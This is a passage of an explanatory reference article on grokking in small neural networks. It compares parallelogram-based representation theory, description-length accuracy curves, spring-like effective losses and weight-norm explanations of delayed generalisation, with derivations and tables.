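If the matrices have inverses, these equations give E_b⁻¹E_a = E_c E_d⁻¹ = E_f⁻¹E_e. This links E_a, E_b, E_e and E_f, but does not make any two of their products equal. Adding a third parallelogram, E_e E_h = E_f E_g, extends the chain to E_g E_h⁻¹, which gives a new parallelogram, E_a E_h = E_b E_g.

The higher threshold may reflect the size of S₃ rather than this additional step. S₃ has only six symbols, and an addition table that small would probably also need a larger fraction than one with ten. Liu and colleagues also drew the addition curve through the median of several runs, but used the fastest run at each fraction for S₃. A median curve for S₃ could not show an earlier transition and might well show a later one.

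### How far trained networks fall short

The equations also limit what a network can learn when they leave some freedom. To find the limit, Liu and colleagues start with the parallelograms that come directly from two training pairs and add every implicit one. They test each remaining candidate by adding its equation to the list. If the number of independent equations does not increase, the candidate already follows from the others. The resulting set, P(D), contains every parallelogram that the training set D forces on an ideal model. Dividing its size by the number of parallelograms in the full table gives an upper bound on the RQI:

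RQI ≤ |P(D)| / |P₀|,

where P₀ is the set of all parallelograms the task permits. Using P(D) in place of the learned parallelograms in the formula for predicted accuracy gives an upper bound on that quantity as well.

These bounds assume that a trained network forms a parallelogram only if the training examples imply it. Liu and colleagues call this the Alexander principle and describe it as a belief, since a network could start out with a parallelogram by luck. Their runs for p = 10 stayed within both bounds. The accuracy bound applies only to the predicted accuracy, so a network whose head generalises in some other way can score higher, as the S₃ networks apparently did.

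Most trained networks stayed far below the bounds, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen training settings that favour good representations. They illustrate this with p = 4 and six training examples, the two pairs for each of the sums 2, 3 and 4. These examples imply all three parallelograms, so every run of an ideal model would end with even spacing. The trained networks instead produced every arrangement that is possible when some of the equations fail, with all three parallelograms, only one, or none.

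The learning rates affected how often this happened. The networks formed more parallelograms when the learning rate was 0.01 for the embeddings and 0.001 for the head than when the two rates were swapped. A head that learns quickly can fit the six examples while the embeddings are still out of place, which the assumption of an injective head rules out.

The theoretical threshold is therefore best read as a minimum for trained networks. Below it, the data usually do not single out evenly spaced embeddings, and even above it, where they do, a real network can fit the data in another way. The condition n₀ = 2 is also either met or not, so it does not give the accuracy of a network that has learned only part of the structure. *GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) instead uses information theory to estimate how accuracy changes with the amount of data.

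## An accuracy curve from counting bits

The network that Baek and colleagues study receives two of 30 items and has to say whether a certain relation holds between them, for instance whether one number is smaller than the other. Since this task involves no sums, and so no parallelograms, they instead count how many yes-or-no facts are needed to single out the right relation among all relations of the same kind. From that number they derive a curve of accuracy against the amount of training data.

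### Thirty items and 900 pairs

As in the addition task, each item is a bare symbol with a trainable embedding, which has two dimensions by default. The standard head takes the two concatenated embeddings and outputs the probability that the relation holds. Thirty items give 900 ordered pairs, including each item paired with itself, and a random subset of these is the training set.

Baek and colleagues tried four relations. Equality modulo 3 holds if two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so it sorts the 30 items into three classes of ten. Equality modulo 5 sorts them into five classes of six. The ordering holds if the first number is smaller than the second. The complete bipartite graph splits the items into two groups, and the relation holds between any two items from different groups.

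### Description length

Suppose a learner knows that it faces an ordering, but not which one. If there are C relations of the kind it has in mind, the description length is

b = log₂ C,

the number of bits needed to specify one of them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, since on average it can do no better than halve the list of candidates. Baek and colleagues conclude that full generalisation takes at least b training examples.

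For equality modulo 3, each of the 30 items belongs to one of three classes, so there are about 3³⁰ possibilities and b ≈ 30 log₂ 3 ≈ 47.5 bits. Renaming the classes gives the same relation, so this count includes duplicates, and correcting for them lowers b to about 45. With five classes, b ≈ 30 log₂ 5 ≈ 69.7 bits. The complete bipartite graph needs one bit per item to specify its group, so b is about 30.

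Thirty items have 30! possible orderings, and log₂(30!) is about 107.7. Baek and colleagues use the approximation n log₂(n/2), which gives 117. Their estimate is too high because they divide n by 2, whereas the usual form of Stirling's approximation divides it by e ≈ 2.72.

If a relation has no structure, every pair is a separate fact and b = 900. Knowing some pairs then gives a learner no information about the others, so no network can generalise except by luck.

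### Balls and buckets

Baek and colleagues derive an accuracy curve from b by treating the b bits as buckets and the m training examples as balls thrown into them at random. Each example reveals one bit, and it adds no information if the learner already has that bit.

One example misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/b, and all m examples miss it with probability (1 − 1/b)^m. The expected share of the bits that the learner has is therefore

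f(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/b)^m.

Baek and colleagues take f as the share of all pairs whose answer the learner can infer. With m = b examples, f is about 63%, because many of the examples repeat information already in others.

To find the critical training fraction for a target α, set f(m) = α, solve for m and divide by the number of pairs N:

p_c = (1/N) × log(1 − α) / log(1 − 1/b).

When b is large, this is close to (b/N) × ln(1/(1 − α)). Making 90% of the answers inferable thus takes about 2.3b examples. For equality modulo 3, that is 108 of the 900 pairs, a fraction of 0.12. For the ordering it is 247 pairs, or 0.27. (Using 117 bits for the ordering would raise the fraction to 0.30.)

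The curve has no sharp threshold, so this critical fraction depends on the chosen target. The curve has no fitted constants and depends on the relation only through b.

### Lucky guesses

A learner can also be right about pairs it cannot infer. If p* is the probability that the relation holds for such a pair, the best policy is to give the likelier answer, and the expected accuracy becomes

f(m) + max(p*, 1 − p*) × (1 − f(m)).

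With k equal classes, two random items share a class with probability about 1/k. Always answering "no" is therefore right about two thirds of the time for equality modulo 3 and four fifths of the time for equality modulo 5. For the bipartite graph, a guess is right half the time.

For the ordering, Baek and colleagues consider three items x, y and z when the learner is given only that x < y. The possible orders are then x < y < z, x < z < y and z < x < y. x comes before z in two of these, and z comes before y in two, so the best guess about either pair is right two thirds of the time.

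The table applies their formulas, with 107.7 bits for the ordering.

| Relation | Description length (bits) | Training fraction for 90% of answers inferable | Training fraction for 90% accuracy with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bipartite graph | 30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Equality modulo 3 | 47.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Equality modulo 5 | 69.7 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Ordering | 107.7 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy depends a good deal on how often guessing is right. Equality modulo 5 has a longer description than equality modulo 3, yet it reaches 90% accuracy with slightly less data because "no" is more often the right answer.

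Two thirds is a crude figure for the ordering. A learner with no data would be right only about half the time. With more data, the training set often provides strong evidence about pairs it does not settle. If a learner knows that x is larger than nine other items and knows nothing about z, there are 11 equally likely places for z, and only one of them is above x, so the guess "z < x" is right ten times out of eleven.

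Baek and colleagues therefore also computed the best achievable accuracy by simulation. For random training sets, they counted every pair that follows from the known properties of the relation. For each remaining pair, they estimated p* from the class memberships or orderings still compatible with the data. They report that the results roughly agree with the bucket formula.

### What the networks did

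Baek and colleagues then trained networks on equality modulo 3 and on the ordering, using a range of training data fractions. The networks' accuracy roughly followed the theoretical curve but rose at somewhat larger fractions.

They counted accuracy over all 900 pairs, including the training pairs, to match the theory. High accuracy is therefore less impressive when the training set is large. On equality modulo 3, a network that memorised its training pairs and answered "no" to everything else would score 90% at a training fraction of 0.7. At 0.12 it would score only 71%, whereas the formula with guesses predicts 97%, so the early part of the curve is what tests the theory.

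The size of the delay depended on the head. The standard head receives both embeddings side by side. One alternative receives the difference E_x − E_y, and another receives the square of each coordinate of that difference. For equality modulo 3, the squared difference with no hidden layer came closest to the theoretical limit. For the ordering, the plain difference with no hidden layer came closest.

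These forms suit the relations. If training gathers the items of each class at one point on a line, the squared difference is zero for two items of the same class and positive otherwise, so the last step only has to check whether the number is small. Swapping the items does not change the squared difference, so the network must give (4, 7) and (7, 4) the same answer. An item's difference from itself is always zero. For the ordering, the ideal embedding places the numbers on a line in the right order, and the sign of the difference gives the answer. If x is to the left of y and y is to the left of z, then x is to the left of z, so the network does not have to learn this inference separately.

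Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, turn this into a definition by calling a representation and head optimal if together they guarantee every general property of the relation. Random embeddings with a head that memorises each pair are therefore not optimal, even with a perfect score on the training set. The right form of representation also depends on the relation. When they trained small networks to tell who descends from whom in the Kennedy family tree, the embeddings spread out over a plane, and person A was a descendant of person B if A's embedding lay inside a cone starting at B's. A single difference along a line could not express this relation, because it would rank one cousin above another when neither descends from the other.

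### The inductive gap

The description length b is calculated for a learner that is given the kind of relation in advance. A network with a general-purpose head has to learn from examples that (4, 7) and (7, 4) have the same answer. Baek and colleagues call the additional information it needs the inductive gap. They also use the term for the part of the delay that depends on the architecture, and their experiments compare this part.

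A much older result shows how large such a gap could be. Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, studied tables in which the rows are of at most k types, so that many items behave identically. Equality modulo 3 is such a table with k = 3. But a learner that knows only about the row types must still learn what each type of row looks like. For 30 items their count allows up to

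3 × 30 + 27 × log₂ 3 ≈ 133 bits,

compared with 47.5 for a learner that knows it faces an equivalence relation. In the bucket formula, the additional 85 bits would raise the critical fraction from 0.12 to 0.34. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows which list of candidate relations, if any, corresponds to a given network.

The main weakness of the inductive gap as an explanation is that the theory does not predict its size, so any delay can count as a gap. The heads that did best were also the smallest, and a head with no hidden layer has little capacity to memorise. Its advantage could come from this limited capacity or from easier training, as well as from needing fewer examples to discover the relation's properties. A fairer test would vary the form of the head while keeping its capacity fixed.

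The closest thing to a later test seems to be *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, which the same three researchers wrote with Riya Tyagi. Its tasks included equality modulo 5 on 40 numbers, for which the bucket formula gives a critical fraction of 0.13, but it compares networks with one another rather than with a bit count. Networks whose last layer scored each answer by its distance from the internal vector needed about as much data as standard networks, or much less. A task's description length is the same for both kinds of network, so it cannot explain this difference. The distance-based layer also does not build in the relation's symmetry, since it compares the internal vector with each answer rather than the two items with each other. The amount of data a network wastes evidently depends on more than whether its head has the relation's properties. *Rethinking the Harmonic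 Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) repeats the claim that such networks need less data, but notes that research on them has been limited in scope.

### When an example is worth less than a bit

The bucket formula treats every example as one random bit. Examples in fact carry very different amounts of information. Baek and colleagues give the case of ordering the numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose the learner has already worked out the order of 0 to 4. The example 4 < 5 then also settles 0 < 5, 1 < 5, 2 < 5 and 3 < 5. The example 0 < 9 never settles any other pair, because nothing lies below 0 or above 9. (They write that it never provides extra information, which is too strong. To a learner that has seen nothing else, it is worth a full bit like any other comparison.)

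Answers also carry less information when one is more common than the other. On equality modulo 5, four answers in five are "no", so each answer provides at most 0.72 bits on average, and obtaining the 69.7 bits takes at least 97 examples. Overlap between examples raises the number needed slightly, because among 108 random pairs, about 98 are distinct comparisons of two different items, counting mirror images once and excluding items paired with themselves.

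Full generalisation takes at least b examples only if the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the relation. Goldman and colleagues point out that a teacher who knows the order can specify it completely with the n − 1 pairs of neighbours, because the choice of pairs itself provides information. For 30 items that is 29 examples, far fewer than b = 107.7. Their work also gives b a more exact meaning, as a limit on the number of mistakes. A learner that always predicts what the majority of the remaining candidates imply makes at most b = log₂ C mistakes, in whatever order the pairs arrive, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates. For the ordering, that is at most 107 mistakes over all 900 pairs.

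Learning the last few per cent of the ordering takes a lot of training data, because a learner must see every neighbouring pair in one direction or the other. No combination of other comparisons can establish that 14 < 15, for example. By this reference's own calculation, a random training set has an even chance of containing all 29 neighbouring pairs only when the training fraction reaches about 0.85. The bucket formula does not capture this difficulty, since it puts the inferable share at 99.9% by then. Baek and colleagues observed that networks easily reach about 90% accuracy on the ordering but struggle to reach 100%, which they attribute to the neighbouring pairs.

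The bipartite graph shows that the formula is also too smooth at the low end. Each training example tells the learner whether two items are in the same group, and the learner can combine these facts: if a and b are in different groups, and b and c are too, then a and c are in the same group. It can therefore infer the answer for any two items connected by a chain of training pairs. With 15 examples, most chains are short, and the learner can infer only about 15% of the 900 answers, whereas the formula gives 40%. With 68 examples, nearly all the items belong to one cluster, and the learner can infer about 97% of the answers, whereas the formula gives 90%. These figures are again the reference's own estimates. The true curve starts lower than the formula's and climbs more steeply because a single example can join two large clusters.

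The formula does not include the learning rate, number of training steps or initial weights, and it assumes that the learner draws every available conclusion. Baek and colleagues note that generalisation may come much later in training, so a network that seems to lack data may only need more training. They deal with learning rates in a separate theory.

### Bits and linear equations compared

The bit count applies to many tasks that the linear equations for the addition table cannot handle. It does not require sums or any assumption about how the head treats two nearby vectors. It also predicts partial success. One number per task is enough to compare an ordering with an equivalence relation before training any network.

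Counting bits does not predict what the embeddings will look like, and it treats all training sets of the same size alike. The equations of Liu and colleagues distinguish between such sets and identify the parallelograms that each one implies. Doing something similar for the ordering requires tracing the consequences of the actual pairs, as the simulations by Baek and colleagues do.

The two approaches agree on the effect of size. The number of pairs grows as n², while the description length of an ordering grows only slightly faster than n. Going from 30 items to 100 lowers the formula's critical fraction from 0.27 to 0.12 for the ordering, and from 0.12 to 0.04 for equality modulo 3. Baek and colleagues used 30 items in all of these experiments, so they did not test this prediction.

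## How long the structure takes to form

The linear equations identify the arrangement that an ideal model must end up with, but neither they nor the bit count includes time. Liu and colleagues add a rule for how the embeddings reach that arrangement, in which training pairs with the same answer attract each other as if joined by springs. From this rule they calculate how many training steps it takes for even spacing to appear.

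### Where the attraction comes from

Liu and colleagues motivate the rule with a linear head trained on squared error. Let r be the sum E_i + E_j that reaches the head. The head outputs Ar + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector, and the loss on an example with target y is

ℓ = ½|Ar + b − y|² + (γ/2)‖A‖².

The second term is weight decay on the head, with strength γ. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent moves r according to

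dr/dt = −η_x Aᵀ(Ar + b − y),

where η_x is the learning rate of the embeddings. The bracket is the head's error on this example, and multiplying by Aᵀ turns it into a direction in which to move r.

A second training pair with the same answer has a sum r′ and obeys the same equation with the same A, b and y. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(r − r′)/dt = −η_x AᵀA(r − r′).

The target and the bias cancel. The two sums approach each other at a speed proportional to the distance between them, like the ends of a stretched spring in thick syrup, with AᵀA as the stiffness.

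Liu and colleagues get to this equation by a longer route and then simplify it further. In total, they make these approximations:

- The head is linear, whereas the heads in their experiments are multilayer perceptrons.
- The sums r and r′ move freely, although each consists of two embeddings that also appear in other sums.
- The equation for b omits the term Ar, so b approaches the target exponentially: b(t) = (1 − e^(−2η_A t))y, where η_A is the head's learning rate.
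- The two sums lie symmetrically about the origin, r′ = −r, which removes the target from the equation for A.
- η_A goes to zero, so A keeps its initial value.
- AᵀA equals the identity matrix, which Liu and colleagues justify by the usual random initial weights. (With one-dimensional embeddings AᵀA is a single number, so this only changes the unit of time.)

The attraction does not require the simplified bias or the symmetric placement, since the subtraction above works without them. The symmetric placement would not last, because a force that depends on the target, η_x e^(−2η_A t) Aᵀy, also acts on each sum. It pushes both sums in the same direction and moves their midpoint away from the origin. This force hardly fades when the head learns very slowly.

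For two pairs with different answers, the target forces do not cancel, and the remaining term, η_x Aᵀ(y − y′), keeps the two sums apart. The effective loss omits this term. It attracts pairs with the same answer but does not repel pairs with different answers, so something else must stop all the embeddings from merging.

### Why the embeddings do not collapse

Liu and colleagues average the energy of the springs over P₀(D), the set of parallelograms that come directly from two training pairs:

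ℓ₀ = (1/|P₀(D)|) Σ ½|E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|².

(Their main text leaves out the factor ½, which doubles every rate below and changes nothing else.) Gradient descent on ℓ₀ could lower it simply by shrinking all the embeddings. They therefore divide by the total squared length:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀/Z₀, where Z₀ = Σ|E_k|².

Dividing ℓ₀ by Z₀ is meant to make the loss independent of scale, and does not follow from the linear head. Doubling every embedding multiplies both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along the direction that rescales all the embeddings together, so Z₀ stays constant during training.

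Liu and colleagues give the sum of the embeddings, C = ΣE_k, as a second conserved quantity, but their proof omits a term. The full equation of motion is

dE_i/dt = −(1/Z₀) ∂ℓ₀/∂E_i + (2ℓ₀/Z₀²) E_i.

The first term vanishes when summed over all embeddings, because the contributions from each parallelogram cancel. The second term sums to (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)C, so a nonzero C grows until the loss reaches zero. This does not affect their results, because they apply the equation to normalised embeddings with the mean subtracted, so C starts at zero and stays there.

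Both quantities are needed to rule out a collapse. A constant Z₀ alone would still allow all the embeddings to meet at one point away from the origin. If C is also zero, they could meet only at the origin, but then Z₀ would be zero too.

Liu and colleagues also tried this kind of loss on MNIST. They gave each image of a digit a two-dimensional vector and let the vectors for the same digit attract each other for 100 steps. The vectors gathered into one cluster per digit, and the clusters stayed apart without any repulsion in the loss.

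### The grokking rate

Because ℓ₀ is quadratic, the forces are linear in the embeddings. Let R be the list of all embeddings and H the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. Liu and colleagues write

dR/dt = −HR, with the solution R(t) = Σ a_i v_i e^(−λ_i t).

Each eigenvector v_i is a pattern of displacements that keeps its shape as it decays, a_i is its initial amplitude, and the eigenvalue λ_i is its rate of decay. Two eigenvalues are always zero, one for shifting the embeddings and one for stretching them. The next one, λ₃, is the grokking rate. If λ₃ is zero, the training set leaves some uneven arrangement possible, and nothing removes it. If λ₃ is positive, the slowest distortion shrinks by a factor of e in

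1/(λ₃η) steps,

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings.

This linear equation also lacks the term that conserves Z₀. Patterns could only decay or stay constant, so the total length would fall. With the missing term restored, the equation becomes

dR/dt = −HR + gR, where g = 2ℓ_eff/Z₀.

The amplitude of each pattern now changes as da_i/dt = (g − λ_i)a_i. Since g is the same for all patterns, it cancels from the ratio of any two amplitudes. If a₂ is the amplitude of the evenly spaced pattern, then

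a_i(t)/a₂(t) = [a_i(0)/a₂(0)] e^(−λ_i t).

The evenly spaced pattern grows until it accounts for all of Z₀, and every distortion fades relative to it at exactly the rate in the simpler equation, so the timescale 1/λ₃ is correct. The ratio also depends on the starting point, so random initial embeddings that contain little of the evenly spaced pattern take longer to straighten out.

### The rate for four symbols

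For p = 4 the grokking rate can be worked out by hand. The results here are the reference's own, and they leave out the common factor 1/Z₀. With every term on the left, the three parallelogram equations for the sums 2, 3 and 4 are

E_0 − 2E_1 + E_2 = 0,
E_0 − E_1 − E_2 + E_3 = 0,
E_1 − 2E_2 + E_3 = 0.

Moving E_0 and E_3 by +½ and E_1 and E_2 by −½ changes the left-hand sides by 1, 2 and 1. This distortion decays at a rate equal to the average of the squares of these changes over the parallelograms in the training set. With all three parallelograms, the rate is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, and no other distortion decays more slowly. With only the parallelograms for sums 2 and 4, it is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the training set contains the parallelogram for sum 3 and one of the other two, the slowest distortion has a slightly different shape and a rate of (5 − √5)/2, or about 1.38. A single parallelogram leaves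 an extra degree of freedom, so the slowest rate is 0.

Once two of the equations hold, the third doesn't change the final arrangement, but it can double the speed at which the embeddings reach it. The slow distortion violates the equation for sum 3 most, and without that equation the other two correct the distortion only weakly. More data can therefore speed up learning even when it doesn't change the final structure.

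Training sets of the same size can also have very different rates, depending on which parallelograms they contain. For p = 4 one can go through every possible training set:

| Training examples | Sets with rate 0 | Rate 1 | Rate 1.38 | Rate 2 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 207 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 167 | 14 | 28 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 68 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 1.02 |
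| 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The average rate rises steadily, but no individual set has a rate between 0 and 1. In a finite table, the predicted time for a given training set is either infinite or a specific number, so the smooth divergence near the critical fraction appears only in averages over many sets. The rate still varies between sets in larger tables. For p = 10, the 47-example training set that leaves E_0 free has a rate of zero.

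*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* finds a similar slowdown in a different model.

This October 2026 paper separates the weights that carry the answer from "nuisance" weights that must fade before the model generalises. The nuisance weights fade more slowly closer to the edge of the range where the model can fit its training set exactly, because the smallest relevant eigenvalue goes to zero at that edge.

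### Predicted and measured times

Liu and colleagues calculated λ₃ for many random training sets with p = 10. It was usually zero below the threshold of 0.4, but above it λ₃ rose on average with the amount of data, so the predicted time fell. The trained networks, whose embeddings had a learning rate of 0.001, also reached an RQI of 0.95 in fewer steps as the training set grew, but the numbers of steps did not match the prediction.

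An exact match would have been surprising. A distortion shrinks only by a factor of e in 1/(λ₃η) steps, whereas a parallelogram counts towards the RQI only once its two sums agree within a small tolerance. Shrinking a gap from 1 to 0.01 takes ln 100, or about 4.6, times as long. The comparison can therefore test only whether the measured time is proportional to 1/λ₃, and Liu and colleagues claim only a shared trend.

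They also compared the paths of one-dimensional embeddings during training with the paths that the effective loss predicts. The two sets looked alike, and both reached even spacing after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when the slowest distortion should have shrunk to 5% of its initial size. Liu and colleagues first rescaled the network's embeddings to zero mean and unit variance, so the comparison tests the embeddings' relative positions but not their overall size, which other researchers consider the main influence on the delay.

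### The weight norm as a rival explanation

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, argue that a network first memorises its training set with large weights and generalises once weight decay has made them small enough. If ω is the strength of weight decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηω. When the gradients are small, the squared norm V therefore falls roughly as e^(−2ηωt). The time it takes to fall from its value at memorisation, V_mem, to the value at which the network generalises, V*, is

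(1/(2ηω)) ln(V_mem/V*).

Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the same group fitted the formula's constants on one setting and used the formula to predict the delay in 26 other runs. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The fitted constants include a correction for AdamW, the optimiser they used. According to the earlier paper, AdamW shrinks the weights at least as fast as plain gradient descent, but in the later paper the group measured a rate about four times slower.

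To test whether the weight norm causes the delay or is only correlated with it, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a small network on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Without any constraint on the norm, the network reached 90% test accuracy when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training from the same initial weights, but rescaled all the weights together after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value.

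| Norm, relative to 54.6 | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every weight norm tested, so generalisation does not require a particular norm. For relative norms ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, the time to generalise grew as e^(7.64ρ), so a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the time. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because training soon reversed the change in norm.

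The effect has limits. In a model with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size, fixing the norm of any one group of weights only weakly affected the time. On sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few of many input bits, a high norm delayed generalisation no more than weak weight decay did.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, then examined how the norm affects the delay. Larger weights also produce larger logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. To separate the two effects, he kept the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. With cross-entropy, a norm 15% higher lengthened the delay 3.4-fold, and restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the increase for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. With squared error, the loss in Liu and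 colleagues' derivation, the higher norm lengthened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 1.9, and the size of the logits did not explain the increase.

Truong also found that rounding errors distort the results at high norms. At a relative norm of 1.25, a network generalised after about 25,000 steps in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but still had not generalised after 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic. The exponential law is therefore most reliable up to a relative norm of 1.15, and the slower growth the group had reported at 1.30 may be a result of rounding errors.

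Most of this evidence comes from one group in Hanoi, but *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) supports part of it. In the 14 of its 20 tracked runs with a clear delay, the norm at memorisation did not predict when the network would generalise (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

The two explanations mostly describe different situations. Liu and colleagues' formula is for ordinary addition, and their effective loss does not distinguish between arrangements of the embeddings for the full table of modular addition. For p = 3, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 2) have the same sum modulo 3, and they contribute |2E_0 − E_1 − E_2|² to the loss. If the embeddings sum to zero, this equals 9|E_0|². The other two sums contribute 9|E_1|² and 9|E_2|², so the total is always 9Z₀, and dividing by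 Z₀ gives a constant. The same cancellation occurs for every odd p (again, this is the reference's own calculation). The loss is therefore no lower for the circles that trained networks form than for any other arrangement.

They also apply to different stages of training. The force on a sum is proportional to the head's error on that example, so it disappears once the head has fitted the training set. The effective theory avoids this by assuming a head that barely learns. Under cross-entropy, Truong's networks fitted their training examples within about 200 steps and generalised thousands of steps later, when little error was left to move the embeddings. This may also explain why larger weights slow a network down, even though a stiffer AᵀA should speed up the attraction. Under cross-entropy, larger logits further shrink the errors on fitted examples, which weakens the signal to the embeddings.

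The norm also doesn't explain why more data speeds up generalisation. In the experiments of Truong and colleagues without a fixed norm, networks trained on 30% to 65% of the table for p = 59 all generalised at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4. Since the amount of data hardly changed that norm, it must affect training time in another way, such as by changing how quickly the network reaches the norm. Their main experiments with a fixed norm all used 40% of the table. Repeating them with different amounts of data would show how much of the data's effect remains when the norm cannot change.

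The claims conflict only if one of them is meant to explain every delay on its own. Power and colleagues' most dramatic run had no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also concludes that grokking does not require it. Truong changed the time grokking took by a factor of up to 2.2 by shifting weight between the embeddings and the output layer, without changing the total norm.

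*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports experiments that varied both the structure of the representation and the norm. Building suitable structure into the representation made models generalise earlier, but a minority of runs stalled, apparently because the intervention also raised the norm. Holding the norm down prevented the stalls and kept the speedup. In the best version, every run generalised, with a median speedup of 8.6 times. The speedup grew as the norm was held lower.

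## When the head learns faster than the representation

The spring model assumes that the head stays nearly fixed. In a real network, the head learns at the same time as the embeddings and may fit the training examples before the embeddings have moved far. Liu and colleagues studied this competition experimentally, and other researchers have since written equations for it, usually for two examples at a time.

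### Four phases

Liu and colleagues classify each run by the steps at which its training and validation accuracy reach 90%, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training accuracy reaches 90% | Validation accuracy reaches 90% | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
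| Confusion | No | No | – |

The borders between phases are conventions, and a network that would have generalised at step 150,000 counts as memorising. The small validation set also adds some noise. For the addition table with p = 10, the training set contained 45 of the 55 examples and the validation set the other 10, so a network can make at most one mistake and still count as generalising. On average, about one validation example has an answer that never occurs in training, so an unlucky split can put even a network with perfectly spaced embeddings in the memorisation phase.

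One set of runs varied the learning rates of the one-dimensional embeddings and of the head between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². A fast head with slow embeddings memorised. A very slow head with fast embeddings generalised, but only after a long time, because the head took so long to learn. Comprehension required embeddings that learned faster than the head, though not too much faster.

They then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 10⁻³ and varied the head's learning rate and weight decay, for addition and for the permutation group S₃. All four phases appeared in both tasks. With a fast head, light weight decay led to memorisation and heavy weight decay led to confusion, where the model could not fit even the training set. The grokking phase always lay between comprehension and memorisation. Small initial embeddings and large batches (many examples per training step) favoured comprehension, while weight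 decay on the embeddings made little difference.

These runs all used a fixed share of the table, 0.82 for addition and 0.67 for S₃, so the diagrams do not show how the borders move when the amount of data changes.

### How capable the head should be

Baek and colleagues varied the head's depth instead of its speed. They trained heads 10 units wide on 60% of the pairs, using their four relations among 30 items. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate depth. Heads with too few layers could not fit even the training pairs, while those with too many could fit them from almost any arrangement of the embeddings, so the embeddings received no useful signal. The best range of depths was slightly different for the ordering. Depth also affects how easily gradient descent can train a head, so these runs do not isolate the effect of capacity.

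Restricting the head also helped the transformer that learned addition modulo 53. The network grokked when its embeddings and remaining layers had the same optimiser settings. It generalised much earlier when Liu and colleagues applied weight decay only to the head. A high enough rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed the delay, and the network generalised in under 1,000 steps.

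In the small addition networks, by contrast, weight decay on the head did not help. Liu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the difference comes from the number of embedding dimensions, since a head that receives 256 numbers per symbol has many more ways to memorise than one that receives a single number.

The pattern changed again for images of handwritten digits. With the last layer as the head, the experiments varied its learning rate and the weight decay of the whole network. The network memorised when both were low, whereas in the addition task it memorised when the head learned fast. A fast head is therefore not always the cause of memorisation. The comparison is loose, because the "representation" here is two trained layers rather than a table of embeddings, and the threshold for validation accuracy was lower, at 60%.

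### Two embeddings and one head

To explain why the ratio of the learning rates matters, Baek and colleagues analysed two items that should end up in the same place, such as 1 and 4 in equality modulo 3, which belong to the same class. The derivation is like the one for a slow head, except that the head now learns too.

Suppose that the embeddings have one dimension and lie at distances c and −c from their midpoint. Between them the head is approximately a straight line with slope a. Once the head has the right average output, its two answers miss the common target by ac and −ac, so the loss is a²c². Write η_x for the learning rate of the embeddings and η_A for that of the head. Gradient descent then gives

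da/dt = −2η_A c²a,

dc/dt = −η_x a²c.

Both quantities shrink, and each slows down as the other gets smaller. The loss reaches zero if the embeddings meet (c = 0), but it also reaches zero if the head becomes flat between them (a = 0). Which of these happens depends on the quantity

C = a²/(2η_A) − c²/η_x.

Its rate of change is

(a/η_A)(−2η_A c²a) − (2c/η_x)(−η_x a²c) = −2a²c² + 2a²c² = 0,

so C keeps its initial value throughout training. If C is positive, a cannot reach zero, because C would then be zero or negative. The embeddings must meet, and the slope ends at √(2η_A C). If C is negative, the embeddings cannot meet. The head goes flat, and the half-distance ends at √(−η_x C).

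If a and c start out equal, C is positive only when η_x > 2η_A, so the embeddings must learn more than twice as fast as the head. For random starting values, Baek and colleagues assume normal distributions with standard deviations σ_a and σ_c and obtain the probability of merging:

(2/π) arctan[(σ_a/σ_c) √(η_x/(2η_A))].

The table, calculated for this reference from these formulas, shows how the outcome depends on the ratio of the rates. The two middle columns assume that a and c start equal, and the last column assumes equal standard deviations.

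| Embedding rate ÷ head rate | Final distance, share of initial | Final slope, share of initial | Probability of merging, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
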